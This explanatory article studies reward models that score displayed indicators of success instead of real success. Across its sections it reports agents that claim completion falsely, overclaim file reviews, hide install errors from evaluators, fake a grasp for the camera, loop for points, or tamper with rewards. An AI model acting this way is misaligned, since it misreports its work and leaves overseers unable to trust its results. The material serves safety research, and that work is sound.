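# Reward models that score displayed indicators of success rather than success itself

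## Reward models, success and the signs of success

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour, and developers use its scores to train that system. They use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula. A short program can count points in a video game, for example, but it can't tell whether an assistant found the right hotel. The reward model scores each attempt from a record of it, such as screenshots, a list of clicks and the assistant's text. This record usually contains signs that accompany success but are not success itself, such as a scoreboard or a message that the task is complete, and a reward model can come to score those signs instead of the task.

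*Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade web agents, opens with a small example. The task was to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025. The agent clicked 31 March. Next to the click stood a line of reasoning according to which the agent had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed the correct date. The grader, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, had the wrong click in its input and passed the attempt anyway. (The researchers had rewritten the reasoning for their experiment; with the agent's original wording the same grader failed the attempt.)

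Success here means that the world ends up as the task required, which in this example means a search for a stay that begins on 30 March. An indicator is anything the reward model can see that normally goes with success but is not success itself, such as the sentence about the confirmed date. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing actions or words. A policy that acts in a game or on a computer is usually called an agent. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the observations, the actions and any text the agent wrote. The reasoning text between actions is called the chain of thought.

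### Three kinds of reward model

The simplest reward models are neural networks that researchers fit to rewards they already know. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this for Atari games. They recorded an expert policy's play, marked each step 1 if the game awarded a point and 0 if it didn't, and used regression to train a network to reproduce those numbers from the four latest frames of the screen. Nobody needs such a model to play Atari, since the game already supplies the reward, but having the right answer for every frame lets an experimenter see where the learned function goes wrong. They illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard light goes on whenever the human driver brakes. A reward model fitted to good driving may give credit for braking when the light is on, although the light is never the reason for braking.

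Where no known reward exists, people can supply comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip showed better things happening. An answer took three to five seconds. To turn answers into scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

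P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the scores that the network gives to the moments of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))), so the chance depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 88% if A leads by 2. Christiano and his co-authors compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

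Training then adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. If that probability was 73%, the penalty is 0.31; if it was 27%, the penalty is 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means only "better than a 3", not "done". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the same formula as the standard recipe for chat assistants, with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips.

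A developer can also skip the fitting and prompt an existing language model to grade. When the record includes screenshots, the grader has to be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, gave the open model Qwen2-VL-7B the task instruction and the final screenshot, asked whether the agent had completed the task, and used the answer, 1 or 0, as the reward. Their grader received neither the agent's actions nor its reasoning, but many other graders receive the whole trajectory, including the text, as in the hotel case.

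Prompted graders have spread because the alternatives do not scale. Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out in *OSReward* (2026) that programs for checking the outcome exist for only a handful of curated tasks and cannot score old recordings whose environment is gone. They tested 27 graders on 1,019 trajectories that people had labelled. On a subset of hard cases, the best grader was right less than 70% of the time and the average one 52%, which is close to chance.

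### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes a batch of attempts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters a little. Lambert reduces the most common family of methods, policy gradients, to the direction in parameter space that makes a given action more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was, usually measured against the average. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Measured against the average of 0.5, the two passing attempts count as +0.5 and the other two as −0.5. The update makes every action in the passing attempts somewhat more likely and every action in the others somewhat less likely. This process repeats, often for thousands of batches.

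Apart from a penalty that commonly keeps the policy near its starting point, the calculation uses nothing else about the attempts. If one of the two passing attempts was the hotel search with the wrong date, the update makes the policy more likely to repeat both the wrong click and the sentence about the confirmed date.

A grader that misses real successes does less harm than one that passes failures. Sumyk and Kosovan observe that the first error mainly makes reward rarer and learning slower, while the second reinforces the wrong behaviour. The two errors need separate measures because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them.

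### Measuring a reward model

If a grader passes three of four successful attempts and two of six failed ones, its recall (the share of real successes it passes) is 75%, and its false-positive rate (the share of failures it passes) is 33%. *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of ways to verify the work of computer-using agents, found similar rates for a vision-language grader on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The grader had a recall of 75.0% and a false-positive rate of 27.9%.

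Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how often the policy succeeds. Early in training, it may succeed in 10 of 100 attempts. The grader would then pass 7 or 8 of the successes and about 25 of the 90 failures, so more than three quarters of the reward would go to failed attempts. Testing the grader on an even mix of successes and failures would not reveal this problem.

Fitted networks output a number rather than a verdict of success or failure, so evaluating them requires a measure that doesn't depend on a pass mark. One such measure is AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one success and one failure, the success scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about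 0.83.

All of these figures depend on the test set as much as on the reward model. If every success in the set ends with a confirmation message and no failure does, a scorer that checks only for the message gets a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of zero and an AUROC of 1.

### Who controls the indicator

How much trouble an indicator can cause depends largely on who can make it appear when there has been no success.

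Some indicators are part of the environment. An Atari game's score display changes when the game's program awards points, and normally a player can change it only by earning points. A reward model that reads the display, as one did in the submarine game Seaquest, scores that game correctly without having learned anything about it. Christiano and colleagues covered the display with a black patch in all their Atari experiments because it could "trivially" reveal the reward. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

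The environment produces progress bars, confirmation messages and "saved" notices in response to the agent's actions, and these can be wrong. *LiveUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in applications, describes a task in which the user wanted a sensor record set to medium priority. The interface showed a completed update, so the task passed when judged by the visible screen. Separate reads of the stored record showed low priority, even after a refresh and a reopening. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 61 of 335 failures to premature feedback, such as a tool returning "success" for a keystroke before the screen had redrawn. In both cases, the agent could trigger a misleading message without trying to deceive anyone.

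An agent can claim completion after any attempt, because it writes the claim itself. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) sorted the 125 failed tasks of ParaGUI, a system that divides computer work among parallel agents. Of these, 111 (89%) were false successes, meaning that the system reported success although the true state was wrong. In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of budget. A grader that accepted ParaGUI's final answer without checking it would have a false-positive rate of 89% on these tasks.

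An indicator's class depends on the agent's permissions. The line "all tests passed" counts as evidence from the environment as long as only the test program can print it. Once the agent can edit the test program or write the line to the same log, the line is no more reliable than the agent's own claim that the tests passed.

A policy's control over an indicator matters little while the reward model only grades finished recordings, because the indicator is then as good as its correlation with success. Control matters more under optimisation, when the policy's behaviour starts to depend on what the reward model rewards. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), which studies people who adapt to a scoring rule, calls a response improvement if it changes the thing the rule is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. A policy trained to raise the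 displayed score improves if the only way to change the scoreboard is to score, but if writing a sentence also raises the reward, that is the easiest response.

This also limits what a developer can do with a measured error rate. Sumyk and Kosovan correct for their grader's mistakes by subtracting the false-positive rate from each verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and dividing the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. With a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 27.9%, a pass becomes worth 1.53 and a fail −0.59. Actual successes then earn 1 on average and actual failures 0, as they would with a perfect grader. Training on the corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over training on the raw verdicts.

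But the calculation assumes that every failed attempt has the same chance of passing. Suppose failures that end in a confident report pass 60% of the time and all others pass 20% of the time. The policy will drift towards confident reports, and the false-positive rate measured before training will no longer be accurate. Sumyk and Kosovan did not show their grader the agent's text, so a confident report could not influence it, though misleading screens still could.

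Experiments on Atari games show directly that policies can exploit a reward model's errors. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful training runs and trained new agents with them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true game score collapsed.

### Two neighbouring problems

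"Reward hacking" means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not achieve the intended goal. Displaying indicators of success without succeeding is one form of it.

Its best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. An agent that OpenAI trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. The designers had picked the wrong quantity to reward. The agent earned its points under the rules, without any scoring error by a learned model, so a better view of the boat would not have helped. In the hotel case, by contrast, the goal was right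 and the evidence of failure was already on the screen. The distinction is not sharp, though, because OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The designers were therefore already treating the score as an indicator before they made it the reward.

An agent may also interfere with the machinery that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward function tampering. One of its examples uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly. This kind of tampering bypasses the reward model's scoring, so preventing it depends more on computer security than on how the model was trained.

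They distinguish this from tampering with the input, where the calculation stays intact but receives false information. They imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving. In their small grid world, an agent rewarded for the diamonds in view can add fake diamonds to its own observations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses a related term, measurement tampering, for an AI system manipulating several measurements to create an illusion of good results.

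Input tampering overlaps with the problem of indicators. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with it, because the agent needs the picture to act. That reason disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate inputs. This bears on language-model graders, because a misleading closing message that only the grader will read does not affect the agent's own view of the screen.

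## Why training can settle on the indicator

Training can tie a reward model's score to an indicator in two ways. Sometimes the labels are right, but the indicator predicts them better than anything else in the model's input, so the model learns to score by the indicator. At other times, whoever supplied the labels judged success by the indicator, so the labels are wrong whenever the indicator is.

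Suppose an agent books hotel rooms on a website that shows a confirmation message. If the labeller checks the hotel's own records, the real booking determines the label and usually also produces the message. Label and message go together only because they share this cause, so a false message would leave the label at "failure". If the labeller looks only at the website, the booking affects the label only through the message, which leads the labeller to believe the room was booked. A false message would then change the label to "success".

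The fix therefore depends on whether the labels are correct. If they are, a developer can add cases in which the message and the booking disagree, and the labels will penalise a reward model that relies on the message. But if the labeller also went by the message, those cases will be mislabelled and will strengthen the model's reliance on it, so the labeller first needs better evidence about the booking.

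### Correct labels and a reliable indicator

A small calculation shows why a well-trained model would rely more on the indicator. Suppose successes and failures are equally common and the indicator is wrong in 1% of cases. The model can also infer the real outcome from the rest of the record, but this is harder, and the inference is wrong in 5% of cases. The two errors are independent.

The indicator is 99 times as likely to show success after a success as after a failure (99% against 1%). The reading of the outcome is 19 times as likely to do so (95% against 5%). Because the errors are independent, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. The best possible predictor therefore gives the indicator a weight of ln 99 = 4.60 and the reading a weight of ln 19 = 2.94. It adds each weight if that input shows success, subtracts it if the input shows failure, and converts the total into a probability.

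When the indicator shows success and the outcome looks like failure, the odds of success are 99 to 19, a probability of 0.84. Of 100,000 attempts, 2,950 show this combination. In 2,475 of them the agent succeeded and the model misread the outcome, and in the other 475 the agent failed and the indicator was wrong. Since 2,475 is 84% of 2,950, 0.84 is the correct score for these data. The indicator's log-odds weight (4.60) is larger than the outcome's (2.94), so the indicator always determines which side of 0.5 the score falls on. The model is right in 99% of held-out cases, while a model that ignored the indicator would be right in 95%.

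If a policy switches the indicator on in every failure and half of its attempts still succeed, the same combination contains 2,475 successes and 47,500 failures, and the true probability of success in it drops to 5%. If the policy stops doing the task altogether, the probability is zero, but the model's score is still 0.84 in both cases.

This raises the average score of a failed attempt from 0.02 to 0.85, compared with 0.98 for a real success. A policy that succeeds in one attempt out of ten can therefore raise its average reward from 0.11 to 0.86 without succeeding more often.

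More data of the same kind would not help, because the best weight would still be 4.60. If the indicator were never wrong in the training data, a larger weight would always fit better. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such a case in robotics, where a network could reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. This shortcut solved the training problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove it.

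### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a model learns to depend on something that accompanies the cause of its target instead of on the cause itself. Much of the early evidence comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to predict what an expert would do. The brake-light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), in which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other has the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the masked one drives well. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the brake light there is on, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes.

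"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games in which the expert's previous action was added to the networks' input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. An expert's last action is usually a good guide to the next one, and all the networks reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. Networks without the added information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better than the network that didn't, but played worse.

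De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results on a driving simulator. A network that also received the car's past positions had lower prediction error on held-out data than one without this history (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99). But when driving, it covered 145 units of distance against 269 and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

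To find the true causes, they trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, ran it in the environment with different subsets, and kept the inputs that went with high reward. On the two control tasks, a few dozen episodes were enough. But this method uses the environment's own reward, which someone who needs a reward model usually doesn't have. As an alternative, they asked the expert about situations in which different versions of the network disagreed. This helped on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

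Not everyone accepts the causal explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites one earlier study that instead attributes the failures to covariate shift, where the policy's own actions lead it into situations the training data did not cover. The paper adds that each known case has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone building a reward model, because both explanations predict trouble once the policy's behaviour departs from the training data.

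*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in a reward model "reward confusion". Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it most systematically, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They chose three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated varied behaviour by replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They then labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to the true reward, fitted a reward model to these preferences, and trained a policy on it for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

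| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | Success rates of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% and 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the bad policy in every task. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, which rules out the explanation that it had simply failed to find good behaviour.

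In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning took the arm to speeds far beyond any in that data. In the feeding task, nearly all recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the absolute distance did. Signed distance keeps falling past zero, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

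Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward helped greatly in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly as the number of such inputs grew. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the distance to the mouth is a real cause of the reward and the model had only got the form of that relationship wrong. Removing too much can also do harm. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the feeding reward model, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts, against 97% with full information. The policy itself didn't need to see the food, since one trained on the true reward without seeing it succeeded in 99% of attempts.

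Throughout the experiments, a reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences poorly predicted how good the resulting policy would be. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

These were small networks with named numerical inputs and automatic labels, and none of the inputs was a message declaring success. In the scratching task, an indicator even helped. More data, a larger network and clean labels all failed to produce a working reward model, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had performed a proper scratch. The simulator computed this input, so the robot could not switch it on without scratching.

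### Labels that follow the indicator

In all these experiments the labels came from the true reward. The best-known case of wrong labels involves a simulated robot hand, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People compared video clips of the hand trying to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. DeepMind (2020) also lists the hand as a case of inaccurate human feedback misleading a reward model.

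Christiano and colleagues' training method allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of any answer between 5% and 95%. This works for lapses of attention, which affect good and bad clips alike and largely cancel out over many comparisons. But the camera angle misled the evaluators in the same direction each time, so asking more people to watch the same clips would have produced more of the same wrong answers.

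Written reports can mislead labellers just as a camera angle can. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked from the logs which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, but 774 of 1,140 runs still left files out. In 409 of these (53%) the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. A labeller who approved every report that disclosed no gap would accept those 622 incomplete reviews and at most 366 complete ones, so well over half of the "success" labels would be wrong. These errors would matter because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had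 covered every file.

### What a policy learns from an evaluator with a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed the general case in which the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means training from people's comparisons. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation such as a log, forms a belief about what may have happened, and calculates the return (the attempt's total reward) expected under that belief. The evaluator then chooses between two attempts by the Bradley-Terry formula, using expected returns in place of true ones.

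In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can make its command discard error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r points, where r is 1 here. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, the expected return is half of 1 plus half of −5, or −2.

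| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, agent stops | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

If CUDA installs correctly half of the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator's estimate is also 3.5. An agent that hides errors earns only 3, but the evaluator estimates 4.5, so RLHF selects that agent. RLHF favours hiding whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which here is 83%. Lang and colleagues also ran the example with a simulated evaluator, and the trained policy changed its behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

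Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop without attempting CUDA, which has a true return of 1, but the evaluator estimates its return as −4.4. Attempting CUDA with errors visible has a true return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly because the log shows any failure. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though its true return is lower.

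These two outcomes illustrate the paper's main definitions. The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which the evaluator's expected return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with a policy that is truly optimal:

- The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and it also looks better to the evaluator.
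- It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its true return is lower as well.

The word "deceptive" implies no intention here. It means only that training systematically produces false beliefs because they raise the reward.

According to the central theorem, if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to a truly optimal one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. If J is a policy's average true return and J_obs is its average return as the evaluator sees it, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference, J_obs − J, the evaluation error. This error equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The preferred policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal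 one, so its evaluation error is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification.

### Why a perfect fit does not help

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model in this setting would learn the last column of the table, apart from a constant added to every entry. That column predicts every choice the evaluator makes, so the model would pass any test labeled by the same evaluator. It would still score a hidden failure 2 points above a visible one.

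Showing the reward model more than the evaluator saw would not help either. With the full list of commands, it could distinguish a hidden failure from an agent that stopped early, but both get the same labels. If a developer removed the log from the reward model's input and left the commands in, the trained model would reward the command that discards errors. In the dashboard example, by contrast, masking the indicator was enough because the recorded actions were right.

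The evaluator's belief can go wrong because the theory assumes that the evaluator doesn't know exactly which policy produced the attempt. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs and J would be equal if the evaluator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. A suspicion of 50% may have been reasonable for the agents the evaluator had met before. Once a policy hides every failure, however, a log that mentions only the drivers always conceals one, and an evaluator who knew this would value the log at −5, below a visible failure. The outdated 50% causes the same error in the evaluator's judgment as the outdated 0.84 causes in a reward model.

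### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If a developer knew what evaluators believe when they see each log, the training procedure could account for those beliefs. For each log, it would average the returns of all possible explanations, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes each one, and adjust the reward model until these averages predicted the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four settings where ordinary RLHF had picked the wrong policy. The correction led to the optimal policy in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck.

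The correction failed in the CUDA example with 50% suspicion because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. The evaluator's choices therefore determine only a weighted average of the values of these two successes. A reward model can match every choice and still teach the agent to switch error messages off, by setting a very high value on success with them off and a correspondingly low value on success with them on. Lang and colleagues call this freedom in setting the two values the ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns.

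However, people do not assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and the feedback is the sum of the values of the features the evaluator believes are present. If a hand hovers in front of the ball and the evaluator approves because the hand seems to be holding it, the method attributes the approval to grasping and not to hovering, which gives the policy a reason to learn to grasp.

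This recovers the true return if the feature combinations that occur in reality can be built up by adding and subtracting those that evaluators believe they see. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace this condition. In Lang and Forré's example, a hand should press a button in a two-by-two grid that the evaluator sees only from one side. Some positions look the same from that side, so one could raise the reward for pressing in one of them and lower it in another without changing any feedback. If the developer can assume that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation, the feedback determines the return.

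If no observation leads the evaluator to suspect a hidden error, the feedback alone contains no information about how bad hidden errors are. The approach also needs a description of evaluators' features and beliefs, which nobody has for a realistic task. Lang and Forré propose building a substitute from the internal representations of large pretrained models. A linear translation would have to recover the evaluator's features and beliefs from this substitute, but the features would not have to match one by one. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave the experiments to future work.

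## Scoreboards and other indicators on the screen

In Atari games, Michaud and colleagues took every label from the game's own reward, so the games are a clear example of a reward model that relies on an indicator even though its labels are correct.

To find out which parts of the screen mattered, the researchers made occlusion maps. They blurred one small region of the picture, ran the network again and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Repeating this across the picture produced a heat map, brightest where blurring changed the prediction most. Because the network receives four successive frames, the blur hides an object's direction of movement as well as its exact position.

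In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball usually mattered most. This makes sense because the player is about to score only when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most consistently.

Breakout also shows a score, but its display updates one step after the game awards the point, so the display had not yet changed when the network had to predict the reward. In Seaquest the display changes at once, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed in the corner where the score appears, without recognising any digits.

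A one-step delay therefore determined which network learned something about its game. The delay protects only a reward model that scores each moment as it happens, because a recording of the whole game would also include Breakout's late update.

### Taking the score away

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and ran the same networks again. The Breakout model still predicted 0 and 1 at the right moments, while the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier. They also trained policies for 10 million steps, with and without the score on the screen, and measured how much of the game's true reward each policy earned.

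| Game | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

In Seaquest, the policy with the learned reward lost 24% of its points when the score was removed from the screen. But the policy with the true reward lost 47%, even though its reward had not changed. This is probably because the policies also played from the altered screen, so removing the score affected their play as well as the reward model. In Breakout, the policy with the learned reward lost 37% although its reward model's predictions stayed the same. These figures therefore can't isolate the harm from the Seaquest reward model's reliance on the score. The table also gives only one figure per condition, with no measure of how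 much repeated runs would vary.

A policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still played better than chance. Michaud and colleagues found a clearer example of a wrong reward model with a good policy in a much simpler game.

### A reward for an empty screen

The game takes place on an 11 by 11 grid. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 point when it covers the block. The reward model received one picture from before each move and one from after it. The game's code awards the point if the agent now covers a goal block that was visible before the move.

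For this small picture, Michaud and colleagues calculated the gradient of the predicted reward, which measures how much the prediction changes when each pixel changes slightly. The prediction depended mainly on the picture from after the move. But the true rule also depends on the earlier picture, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. They guessed that the network had learned a different rule that gives 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. With a single goal block, both rules always give the same reward.

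They tested the guess by drawing inputs that the game would never produce:

| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | Negative |

The visible goal block therefore indicated failure, and the model rewarded its absence. Yet in a version of the game with two goals, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The model output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and a slightly negative value otherwise. All or nearly all of these values were wrong, but reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one.

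A change in the reward model's output therefore does not necessarily mean a worse policy. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number changes every prediction but leaves the best behaviour the same, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes may change the predictions only slightly and still have a large effect on behaviour. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods for inspecting networks flag many differences that don't matter. The methods may also miss some that do, so an inspection that finds no problems can give false security.

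The same reward model could fail completely in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes all goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn zero true reward.

### Hiding the indicator

The standard remedy is to cover the indicator before the image reaches the reward model. Christiano and colleagues did this with black patches, and Ibarz and colleagues also blacked out the score. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, covered more of the screen. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward function from about a dozen recorded games ranked from worst to best. They worried that the network would otherwise rely only on the score, for example by detecting how many digits it had.

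| Game | Hidden by Christiano and colleagues | Hidden by Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All games | Score | Score, lives left |
| BeamRider | Enemy ship count | Enemy ship count, sector number |
| Enduro | Speedometer | Bottom half of the dashboard |
| Seaquest | Nothing further | Oxygen meter, count of divers found |
| Hero | Game not used | Power level, inventory |

A developer can apply the same remedy to other tasks in four steps:

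1. List everything in the record that tends to change when the agent succeeds, including counters, meters, messages and the moment at which the recording ends.
2. Cover each item with a constant patch, both in the training data and in everything the reward model will score later.
3. Train a second reward model from scratch on the covered data, with the same labels.
4. Compare the two models on held-out cases, then train a policy on each and compare their true success rates.

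The third step matters because covering the display after training shows only whether the model relied on it. Training had done little to make the Seaquest network learn anything besides the score, so its predictions became noisy when the score was covered. A network trained without the score has to base its predictions on something else.

The second model will often be less accurate on held-out cases, but this is no reason to reject it, because the more accurate model may be the one that a policy can exploit, as in the earlier calculation. Only cases in which the indicator and the outcome disagree can show which model is better.

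It is also safer to hide the display only from the reward model and leave it visible to the policy. In both games that Michaud and colleagues studied, policies trained on the true reward scored lower without the display.

The procedure protects only against indicators that somebody has listed. Christiano and colleagues noticed that the length of an episode can be an indicator too, though it isn't shown on the screen. In many simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so the length of a recording reveals how well the robot did. They removed all variable-length episodes and replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they also withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game.

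Brown and colleagues hid a long list of indicators but left the odometer in Enduro visible. They covered the lower half of the dashboard to conceal the car's position in the race. Their maps show that the reward model gave the odometer some weight, but this did no obvious harm. The resulting policy scored 587 on average, against 84 for the best recorded game, presumably because a car that covers more distance also passes more cars.

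Other displays carry information that the reward model needs. Christiano and colleagues told their human evaluators that it was very bad to let the Seaquest submarine run out of air. The oxygen meter shows how much air is left, and a reward model without the meter can't detect that the air is running low. Brown and colleagues hid the meter, and their Seaquest policy still scored 747, compared with 600 for the best recorded game. They report no run with the meter visible, so it is unknown how much hiding it affected the score.

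### Image generators that wrote the answer

A black patch can cover an Atari scoreboard because the scoreboard stays in one place, but a patch doesn't work when the policy can draw the indicator anywhere in the picture. An early example is *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which trained an image generator with a vision-language model as part of the reward.

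The generator produced an image from a prompt. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, then answered the question "what is happening in this image?", and a program measured how similar in meaning the answer was to the prompt. That similarity was the reward, so an image could earn a high reward only through LLaVA's description of it.

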